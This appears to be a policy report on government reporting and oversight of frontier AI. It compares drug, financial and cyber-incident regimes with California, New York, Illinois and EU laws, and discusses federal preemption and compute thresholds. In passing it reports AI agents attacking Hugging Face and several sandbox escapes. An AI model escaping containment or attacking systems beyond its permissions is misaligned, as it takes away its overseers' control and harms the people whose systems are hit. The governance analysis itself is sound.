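Under the AI laws, this kind of publicity could pressure a company over its published framework, but not over its confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

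### Side effects of drugs and vaccines

Drug regulators collect reports of harm after a product goes on sale. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, while doctors and patients mostly report voluntarily. A 2006 review of 37 studies found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. The system can still work well if the harm is distinctive.

American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach infection in infants, in August 1998. By July 1999 they had 15 reports of vaccinated babies with intussusception, a rare blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Analysts knew roughly the usual rate in unvaccinated babies, and many of the reported cases came within days of a dose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told doctors in July to suspend use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later research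 put the added risk at about one case in 10,000 babies, although estimates varied. Some doctors regretted the outcome, because the infection killed hundreds of thousands of children a year in poor countries, where a slightly risky vaccine would still have saved lives.

The outcome was much worse with the painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in 1999. In a trial that reported in 2000, patients taking it had at least four times as many heart attacks as patients taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck, the manufacturer, argued that naproxen had protected the other group's hearts. Individual reports could not settle the matter, because heart attacks are common in people old enough to need painkillers for arthritis. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to negotiate the wording of a warning with Merck, which took until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial compared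 it with a placebo and found about twice the risk. An FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in America. Others questioned the figure, which applied risks from one group of patients to the whole country.

Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. It also told the agency to search large sets of health records for side effects instead of waiting for reports.

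### When the data led to action

These cases differ in how much officials knew, but at least as much in who examined the information and what they could do next.

| Case | Information available before the worst harm | Who examined it | Power to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archegos | Partial but alarming, in Europe | Apparently nobody in time | Supervisors could press the banks but not Archegos |
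| Treasury market, March 2020 | Two years of growth, then a gap | Researchers, mostly afterwards | The Fed could buy bonds |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Plenty | About 20 supervisors | Strong, but supervisors used it late |
| Toxic releases | Named companies and annual amounts | Journalists, campaigners and investors | Public pressure, then a new law |
| RotaShield | 15 reports | Vaccine safety analysts | Officials could suspend their recommendation |
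| Vioxx | A large trial four years before withdrawal | FDA reviewers and outside scientists | The FDA had to negotiate over warnings |

Common identifiers made it practical for European regulators to reconstruct Archegos's positions. They are inexpensive, and nobody seriously argues against them. Accuracy matters too, though the data did not have to be perfect. Fifteen reports were enough to prompt action on the RotaShield vaccine, and a pilot with nine dealers was useful to the SEC. Officials had more trouble when accurate figures measured the wrong thing, as with Silicon Valley Bank's apparently stable deposits.

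An office also needs analysts whose job is to look for a particular danger and tell somebody who can act. Such analysts were at work in the RotaShield case. European regulators held trade reports on Archegos, but that did not mean anyone was watching for a client with dangerous positions at several banks at once.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing legal powers could deal with many of the harms that AI incident reports reveal, and that reviewing those powers would show where the gaps are. Their proposal fits the case of the RotaShield vaccine well, since officials needed no new law to suspend it, but it fits Vioxx poorly because the FDA discovered the gap in its powers while people were taking the drug.

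The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that strong powers are not enough if regulators can always choose not to use them. Congress tried to solve this problem in 1991 by requiring regulators to step in once a bank's capital fell below set levels. The rule did not help with Silicon Valley Bank because the bank's official capital looked healthy. NTIA's plan for open-weight models, which calls for choosing thresholds and responses in advance, would depend just as heavily on choosing the right warning signs.

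In each of these cases, a disaster persuaded legislators to collect the data. The toxics inventory came after Bhopal, Form PF after the 2008 crisis, and the FDA's new powers after Vioxx. The data then helped with later and often smaller problems. This history gives decent evidence that data can improve regulation, but very little evidence about whether governments can build a useful system before the first disaster.

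### How AI differs

America has only about five frontier developers, so an AI regulator could assign a team to each, as the Fed did with Silicon Valley Bank, and would not need millions of company codes to identify them. Identifiers would be more useful for models than for companies, since a company may retrain a model every day. If a test in March and an incident report in May both refer to "the coding model", officials need to know whether they concern the same version.

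Having few companies also makes some comparisons harder. Vaccine analysts knew how often babies develop blocked bowels without the vaccine. Nobody knows how often AI agents normally escape from a sandbox, and data from five companies with different monitoring systems will not establish it quickly. AI testers also have no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is, whereas bank examiners measure deposits and losses in dollars.

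Speed is the more serious difference. If AI developers filed on Form PF's timetable, something they learned in early January would appear in a report due at the end of May. Open-weight models have been catching up so quickly that by the time a report on a closed model's new hacking ability arrived, an open-weight model with the same ability might already be free to download. Eight years passed between the first recommendation on direct repos and the first compulsory reports, which is almost as long as large language models have existed.

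Financial regulators can also repair some of the damage. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the government promised to protect all its depositors, and the panic eased. No official can retrieve model weights that thousands of people have copied.

Drug and financial regulators mostly learn from harms that happen repeatedly, but an AI regulator may not get a second chance to prevent the worst harms. Smaller AI failures do recur, and several sandbox escapes became public in 2026. Reports of such failures could alert a regulator to a serious problem, as the cases of 15 sick babies did with RotaShield, but current state laws probably wouldn't require developers to report most of them.

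## How long it takes from a mandate to working oversight

Oversight works when an agency receives usable reports, can check them, and has staff who act on what they find. Passing a law is not enough to achieve this. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and state officials still had to learn of the attack from the news.

Getting from a bill to working oversight takes six stages. Somebody proposes a law, and the government enacts it. An agency then issues the rules or forms that companies need in order to comply. A company makes the first filing. An official checks a filing against the law's requirements or against evidence from elsewhere. Finally, an official acts on a filing, for example by questioning the company, ordering a test or changing a rule.

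A duty can be in force for months before anyone files a report or reads one, so the date a law takes effect is not one of these stages. That date is still worth recording because it is the one politicians usually announce.

### Where the AI laws stand

In the table, the months to enactment run from the proposal, and the months to each later stage run from enactment. For the European Union, enactment means the day the AI Act entered into force.

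| Stage | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 7 January 2025 | March 2025 | 2025–26 session | April 2021 |
| Enactment | 29 September 2025 (9 months) | December 2025 (9 months); amended March 2026 | 6 July 2026 | August 2024 (39 months) |
| Rules or forms | Portal opened between late January and 11 May 2026 (4–7 months) | Portal opened 10 November 2026 (11 months) | Needed by 1 January 2027 (6 months) | Code of practice, July 2025 (11 months) |
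| *Duties take effect* | 1 January 2026 (3 months) | 1 January 2027 (12 months) | Registration 1 January 2027 (6 months); frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 (18 months) | August 2025 (12 months) |
| First filing | Risk summaries due from early 2026; none made public | Registration due by 1 January 2027; first risk summary probably due 30 April 2027 (16 months) | Registration due 1 January 2027 | Notifications due from August 2025 (12 months) |
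| First check | None announced | Not reached | Audits due from 2028 | First binding information requests, August 2026 (24 months) |
| First action based on a filing | None announced | Not reached | Not reached | None announced |

The proposal dates make some of these laws look faster or slower than they were. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed, in February 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Counting from then, California took almost 20 months to enact a frontier law. Europe's duties for general-purpose models, by contrast, took less than 39 months to enact, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate duties for these models and legislators added them during the negotiations.

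Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53, but New York's duties begin a year after California's. In Illinois, large developers must register from the start of 2027. They must publish frameworks and hire auditors from 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review (2026). Illinois officials will therefore have a list of companies for a year before they can compare any company's conduct with a framework that Illinois law requires.

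The European duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or fine companies for breaking them until August 2026. It sent its first binding requests for information that month, which suggests that its staff had used the intervening year to prepare.

California is the only American state whose duties have been in force long enough to judge, but there is still little evidence to judge them by. In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to say how well the law worked. Six months later, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan still could not tell whether companies were complying. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September, which was a serious action, but it does not count as the last stage because it followed public disclosures. The state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 15 months after Newsom signed the law.

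California could also receive every filing on time and still not develop working oversight. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality unless the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) analyses them and shares what it learns. *Trust but Verify*, written by Ziosi and colleagues a year after the law passed, still treats some basic matters as choices for California to make, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information.

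### The federal law on cyber incidents

The closest American precedent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law on 15 March 2022. It requires companies in 16 sectors, such as energy, health care and finance, to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) traces the law to two attacks, one in which spies entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds and another in which criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier, to shut down. Legislators worried that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of attacks like these.

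More than four and a half years later, nobody has had to file a report under the law. Congress left CISA to decide which companies and incidents the law covers, so the duty to report does not begin until CISA issues a final rule.

Congress gave CISA two years to publish a proposal and another 18 months to finish the rule, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The agency published its proposal on 4 April 2024, less than three weeks late. It then missed the final deadline of October 2025 and a later target of September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and that the review was still going on in November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) puts the expected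 effective date in early 2027, almost five years after the law passed.

The cyber law's delay is probably a poor guide to how long a state AI law will take. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, whereas America has about five frontier developers. The state legislatures also wrote most of the definitions into their AI laws. But the delay is a better guide to what could happen if Congress passed an AI law that left the details to a regulator, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes.

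### What takes the time

An American agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, consider them and publish a final version. The White House reviews important rules before publication, which can take up to 90 days. For the cyber law, CISA first asked for ideas for 60 days, then took comments on its proposal for 90. With a 90-day White House review of the final rule, these periods add up to about eight months, or 11 if the review of the proposal also took 90 days. By late November 2026 the law was 56 months old, so the fixed waiting periods account for only about a fifth of the delay.

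Disputes about definitions took up much of the remaining time. In February 2026, almost four years after the law passed, CISA announced meetings to gather more opinions. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026) lists 14 topics on which the agency wanted advice, eight of them about who the rule should cover. One was whether to write special criteria for code repositories, which could affect whether a company like Hugging Face would have to report a break-in.

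*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many speakers at the meetings wanted CISA to stop covering companies merely because they were large, and that several feared a broad definition of an incident would flood the agency with trivial reports. Officials often replied by asking for better wording or objective criteria. Speakers also objected to having to report the same incident to several agencies. The law excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it has already sent substantially similar information to another federal agency, but CISA's proposal had not identified any existing requirement that would qualify.

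State legislators avoided this delay by writing the definitions themselves, but California now needs another bill to cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. CISA has spent years on its definitions, but it could have adjusted them after an attack like that without going back to Congress. A legislature could write a definition that applies immediately and let an agency add new kinds of incident later.

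Politics can stop the work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security ran out of funding in early 2026, so CISA postponed its March and April meetings until June. The three-month delay was short compared with the other 53 months, but it was unrelated to the difficulty of writing the rule.

An agency also needs people who understand the filings. New York had to create an office to run the RAISE Act, and its centre at Binghamton University opened ten months after the state announced it. The attorney general, who enforces the law, announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review, only six weeks before the law took effect. When the registration portal opened in November, a state spokesperson would not explain how officials would act against a company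 that failed to register, The Paypers reports.

Secure systems take time to build as well. Cal OES's confidential portal for summaries of internal risk was not ready when the duties began. At the CISA meetings, speakers worried about the agency storing details of many companies' unfixed weaknesses, and CISA said it would seek more advice on how to request less information. An agency that requests less can probably start sooner.

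Lawsuits can add years after all this work is finished. Newsom signed California's climate-disclosure laws in October 2023, and in November 2026 an appeals court was still deciding which parts the state could enforce. But a law can stay in force while it is being challenged. The judge in xAI's case refused to block California's law on training data, so companies had to comply while the appeal continued.

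### What has shortened it

SB 53's duties took effect three months after Newsom signed it, mainly because the law itself specifies what a company must publish. Developers could start writing without waiting for an agency, and many already had safety frameworks they could adapt. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page notes that the major developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily before the law required them.

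Starting without rules leaves some terms vague. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after it "discovers" one, but does not define the word. Mondaq advised companies in January 2026 to define it themselves. A careless company could choose a definition that gave it more time. Starting a year earlier seems to justify this risk, provided that officials publish their own interpretation once they have seen how companies behave.

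Temporary channels help too. The same article reports that four weeks after the duties began, Cal OES had not released its official reporting system but had put contact details for reports on its website. CISA has run a voluntary form while its rule is unfinished. On 9 November 2026 it added standard terms for describing attackers' behavior, which make it easier to spot links between apparently separate attacks. Companies can choose not to use the form, so it gives CISA only a partial picture, but the agency's analysts get practice and the questions get some testing before answers become compulsory.

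California and New York gave the work to existing agencies. New York's new office sits inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and California used an emergency office that already had a cybersecurity centre. An existing agency has lawyers, buildings and a budget from the first day, but it may not have anybody who can judge a claim about an AI model, and hiring such people often takes the longest.

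Voluntary agreements have been faster than any of the laws. Government experts at CAISI found the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53. No American state has yet announced a comparable finding from a compulsory report. But companies can set limits under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI did when it let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack.

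Even the sponsors of the state laws have turned to voluntary measures to save time. In September 2026 Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, asked AI companies to negotiate a shared framework for pacing development, with outside bodies to verify it. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they thought the pace of AI was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action", but they did not want the framework to replace legislation.

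### The delays and the pace of AI

UK AISI found that open-weight models trail the leading closed models at hacking by four to seven months, which is a useful comparison for these delays. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous new hacking ability on the day a governor signs a reporting law, and open-weight models catch up at that pace. California's three-month wait would end before they caught up. New York's 12-month wait would be two or three times as long as the lag. In Illinois, companies would publish their first compulsory frameworks after 18 months, when the ability might have been freely available for more than a year. The cyber law's 56 months would be at least eight times as long as the lag.

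AI models can improve considerably during one of these waits. While New York was preparing for its law to take effect, OpenAI released two models that solved UK AISI's hardest hacking test, which the institute had expected to last beyond 2026. The second, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out less than three months after the first and cut the estimated cost of a typical success by 61%. If the state's first risk summaries arrive on 30 April 2027, GPT-6.2 Astra will have been on sale for more than five months.

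These comparisons are rough. Hacking is one of the fastest-improving abilities, and UK AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards turned off. The months before a law takes effect are also a one-off delay. How much this delay matters depends on the arrival date, and a government can reduce its effect mainly by starting sooner.

Once companies are filing reports, the delay that matters is the time between a change in a model and an official reading about it. Under New York's quarterly timetable, that delay can be almost four months, which is close to the shorter end of the open-weight lag and doesn't include the time needed to check the filing. The state can shorten the delay much more easily than it could speed up a new law, because its office can ask companies to agree in writing to a shorter schedule.

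## Whether reporting rules survive a change of government

The months an agency spends preparing a reporting system are mostly wasted if the next government cancels it. This happened to the first compulsory American reporting scheme for frontier AI. President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and President Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

### What Biden's order asked for

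Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information that the California and New York laws still do not require. Developers had to report on "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. They had to disclose current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the developers protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests (organised attempts to find a system's flaws). Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

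Commerce began by sending a single compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were building or planning such models. The White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" these reports (Norman-Diamond, 2024). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, she did not say what officials might do with the answers.

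A permanent rule was supposed to follow. The Federal Register (2024) published a proposal on 11 September that would require a company to email Commerce every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Anyone acquiring a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second would have to do the same. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up.

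A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second and pass the 10^26-operation threshold in about 29 days. So the cluster reports would have covered roughly the machines a company needs to train a frontier model in a month.

Under the proposed rule, a company planning to start a training run in February 2027 would have had to give notice by 15 October 2026. If Commerce had sent its questions the same week, it would have had the answers in November, before training began. New York's law does not require companies to register training runs. The proposed rule would also have made it easier than the state laws do to tell an idle developer from one that had stopped filing, because a company with nothing new to declare after its first report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

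### What companies filed before the order ended

Only the 2024 survey is known to have produced compulsory filings. Commerce confirmed that it had collected information through the survey, but did not say how many companies replied. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, and no summary appears to have become public.

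The leading developers raised no fundamental objection to the proposed reporting rule in their comments to Commerce, according to *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024). Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted standardised questions and limits on how the government could use the answers.

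Most of the opposition came from Republican politicians and libertarian groups. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law and that no emergency existed. Bullock thought this was a fair policy objection but a weak legal argument. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used it for purposes well outside weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–01. The plan to collect information indefinitely had less precedent, since Commerce had mostly used these powers for one-off studies of an industry, including a study of AI in 1994.

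Bullock predicted that reporting would last unless the next administration decided to scrap it. Trump scrapped it on 20 January 2025, in an order that revoked many of Biden's policies. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that he initially left in place two of Biden's other AI-related orders, one on data centres and one on cybersecurity. So the scheme ended because a president opposed it, although its legal basis was probably sound and the companies had accepted it.

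The revocation of Biden's executive order halted both the duty to submit safety tests and the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed reporting rule, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. In February 2026 an automated tracker of federal rules still listed that rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as a proposal with no final version.

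Finishing the rule in late 2024 might not have saved it. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel recently completed rules by simple majority if the president agrees. The agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it, so a cancelled rule could have left a future president less able to issue a similar one than the abandoned proposal did. Nearly all of the Defense Production Act's powers were also due to end on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

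### What outlived the order

The federal testing body survived the change of administration. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Its first director left in February 2025. In June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more weight in its mission on security and American competitiveness. A month later its experts found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so its work with companies continued under the new name.

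CAISI probably survived because both sides found it useful and it could not compel anyone, which gave critics of regulation less to attack. But because no act of Congress had set out its duties, Lutnick could redirect it without asking legislators, and a later secretary could do the same or close it.

Finished documents also survived, including NTIA's 2024 report on open-weight models, which Biden's order had commissioned. Anyone can still read the report's plan for warning signs and thresholds, but no office has to carry it out.

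By mid-2026 the Trump administration wanted early access to new models after all. At the start of June, Trump signed an order for voluntary government reviews, with access to a model for 30 days before its release. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* explains that the order gave national security officials 60 days to decide which models to cover and ruled out any compulsory licence or clearance. If Biden's rule had taken effect with a first deadline of 15 April 2025, Commerce would already have had five rounds of quarterly reports to help with that decision.

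### Investigators with and without a statute

Biden also created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order. It began work in 2022 within the Department of Homeland Security and brought together officials and private experts to investigate serious hacks, as the NTSB investigates air crashes. The board could not compel anyone to provide evidence, but its work was still useful. In its 2024 report on the theft of American officials' emails from Microsoft's systems, the board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called the company's security culture inadequate.

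In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board by memo, along with the department's other advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American phone companies. The board never finished that investigation and has not been replaced.

The NTSB has operated since 1967 under administrations of both parties. Its duties are set by statute, and the Senate confirms its five members. Trump dismissed its vice-chair in May 2025, but the board went on investigating. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, is stronger evidence that such agencies can last, because Trump's first-term budgets repeatedly proposed closing it and Congress kept funding it. Congress created the board in the same 1990 law that listed the toxic air pollutants.

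A statute did not guarantee that the Chemical Safety Board would work well, though. It opened only in 1998, after years without funding, and for more than a year from 2020 it had one member out of a possible five. Congress can also withdraw money from a body it created. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised legislators on new technology, but the 1972 law that created the office was never repealed.

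These few cases cannot isolate the effect of a statute, because Congress is more likely to legislate for a body that already has wide support, and that support may be what keeps it open. But the statutes clearly affected who could close a body. To close the Chemical Safety Board, Trump had to persuade Congress to cut off its money, whereas Homeland Security could end the cyber board by itself. Statutes now give less protection to the people in charge, because the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026.

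### How a reporting statute can lose most of its reporters

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 had strong legal foundations. Congress passed it in the annual defence bill, which it enacted over Trump's veto. The act required most small companies in America to tell the Treasury who really owned them, so that criminals could not hide money behind anonymous firms. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file. Reporting began in January 2024, and millions had filed by the end of the year despite several lawsuits.

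In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting, which left only foreign companies registered to do business there, a tiny fraction of the original number. This required no change in the law, because Congress had let the Treasury secretary exempt further kinds of company, with the agreement of the attorney general and the homeland security secretary, if their reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to the authorities. Legislators presumably meant this power for unusual cases.

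The Act still has an advantage over Biden's AI order, because a later Treasury secretary could withdraw the exemption and companies would have to report again without a new act of Congress. Weakened reporting rules have been restored before. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency let factories give less detail about smaller releases to the Toxics Release Inventory. Twelve states sued, and in 2009 Congress restored the earlier requirements.

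The states and campaigners could fight that change because they had used the published figures for years. Nobody outside government had seen the answers to Biden's AI survey, so no outsider lost data they relied on when the reports stopped. Confidential filing protects trade secrets but also leaves a reporting scheme with few defenders. An agency could partly solve this by publishing totals and trends each year.

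A statute with an expiry date also needs political support to be renewed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to the agency CISA helped delay a long-term renewal of a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. That law had lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025. The nine-year limit in Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan would require legislators to reconsider the scheme, but would also let a small group end it by blocking renewal.

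### When Washington overrides the states

California, New York and Illinois passed their AI laws while the federal government opposed such rules. The main threat to these laws is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and ordered Commerce to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. His order could not cancel any state law, because only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress has given it, can do that. SB 53 still took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and New York and Illinois both enacted their laws after the signing.

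Congress could do much more but has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The freeze offered no federal rules in place of the state ones. The federal bills of 2026 are harder to reject because they offer a national reporting law in exchange.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the first of these, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required frameworks from developers with revenues above $500 million, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements. In return, it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the three state frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new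 national standards. Roll Call points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a minimum for state law "into a federal ceiling".

In July the two representatives introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. Every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers, with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI over three years, would also join a public federal register, publish a framework and hire an auditor. These heavier duties would apply to a company with modest sales and enormous spending, which the state laws' revenue test exempts from theirs. A start-up with almost no revenue would still be exempt.

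The bill's definition of an incident is much better than California's. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly qualify, and so would most sandbox escapes.

If the commerce secretary found in writing that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. An initial order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable after a new finding. Such an order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That would leave less room for improvised requests like the one the White House made about Mythos.

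| Proposal | What companies would report | Power to stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Frameworks, transparency reports and incidents within 15 days | None | Blocks laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Transparency reports and incidents within 72 hours; also registration, frameworks and audits for large developers | Temporary orders by the commerce secretary | Replaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting |
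| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | More incidents, plus disclosures and audits on AI systems that help build new ones | No change reported | Replaces only weaker state laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Incidents | Emergency orders | Lets states go further |

The FRONTIER Act has serious weaknesses as a permanent system. The commerce secretary would choose a new under secretary to run it, without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. The bill provides no money and gives officials no power to demand documents after an incident. It also appears to let them raise the compute threshold but not lower it. An administration that disliked the law could raise the threshold until the law covered very few models, much as the Treasury exempted American companies from ownership reporting.

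Preemption makes each of these weaknesses more dangerous because the July version would also remove the state duties that might compensate for them. Suppose Congress passed it and a court then blocked the federal transparency duties as compelled speech, as the Ninth Circuit did with California's climate-risk reports. The bill's ban on state transparency rules would remain, so a state could not fill the gap even with a narrower law limited to plain facts. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that restores states' powers if the federal duties no longer apply or the government stops enforcing them.

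### What the new Congress can do

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026. They will control both chambers from January 2027, but they cannot pass a reporting law alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate.

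Members of both parties support some kind of law. Jacobs's SAFE AI Act outline has a Republican sponsor, and a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members has a Republican co-chair. In September, Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the original package might reach the House floor together in December. But by 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might proceed without him. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

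A narrower measure could pass sooner. House leaders of both parties support adding chip export restrictions to the year-end defence bill. The restrictions under consideration include the Chip Security Act's location checks, which would create part of a compute register in federal law, though only for exported chips.

The new Democratic majorities can start gathering information without passing a law. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and question witnesses, and Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. These inquiries could begin within weeks, and Trump could not veto them. They would be a poor substitute for regular reports, because each committee would ask its own questions and the inquiries would probably stop if Republicans won the chambers back in 2028.

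States may also act faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships in 2027 and have gained full control of six more state governments. Some of these states could copy the existing frontier AI laws.

### Which legal forms last longer

Executive orders last only as long as a president wants them to. They can still be worth issuing because they can take effect quickly. Commerce sent out a survey within three months of Biden's order, sooner than any of the state laws produced a compulsory report. But a president who wants the reporting to continue needs to get a statute through Congress while the order is in force, which Biden's administration had not managed when he left office.

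Federal statutes are harder to remove because repeal requires both chambers of Congress and normally the president. A hostile administration will therefore look for parts it can change alone, such as an exemption, a threshold or a deadline. Legislators can make this harder by writing the main duties and definitions into the law and making it easier for officials to add to them than to cut them back. They can also give states or other outsiders the right to sue when an agency stops collecting reports. These measures leave less room to adjust if the original definitions turn out to be wrong.

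The state laws are protected in a different way, because each state enforces its own. A new governor in California could neglect SB 53 but could not stop New York from collecting incident reports. The same companies operate in both states, so a change of government in one would remove only part of the information. However, a single act of Congress could displace all three state laws.

The most durable arrangement would therefore be a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. The states would continue to receive reports if a future president stopped enforcing the federal law, and companies would still have a federal duty to report if a state repealed its own. Trahan's revision comes close to this. Several earlier schemes failed because one president or department could end the reporting alone. Overlapping federal and state laws would prevent that, though companies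 would file some reports more than once, which the revision's opponents would call wasteful.

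## Whether the rules survive changes in how AI is built

A reporting law can survive changes of government and still fail to cover the models that worried legislators. In California, New York and Illinois, a company's duties begin when it trains one model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main public report on that model is due on release. This works well if dangerous abilities come from very large training runs and the resulting models go on sale. Belfield stated the first assumption in 2024 when arguing for rules based on compute. He expected larger training runs to keep producing better models, but accepted that big improvements in algorithms would weaken his case. Developers have since found several ways to make AI more capable besides larger training runs.

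### Abilities that training compute does not measure

Models also use computing power each time they answer, a stage engineers call inference. In September 2024, when many people expected a much larger successor to GPT-4, OpenAI instead released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. It does better on many tasks the longer it reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that nearly all the other leading developers soon copied the approach. Users can now get better performance from a model by paying for more reasoning, with no change in its training compute.

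Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might require only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. The hundredfold saving is only illustrative, but the general idea is consistent with UK AISI's finding that testers underestimate models when they limit computing during a test. Ansari compared the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of their thresholds accounts for inference.

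The state laws deal better with reinforcement learning after the initial training. According to Mondaq, California's compute count includes it, along with fine-tuning and other material changes. When governments first adopted compute thresholds, experts assumed that about 99% of training compute went into the initial run. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that later stages used 10–20% of training compute and expected that share to grow.

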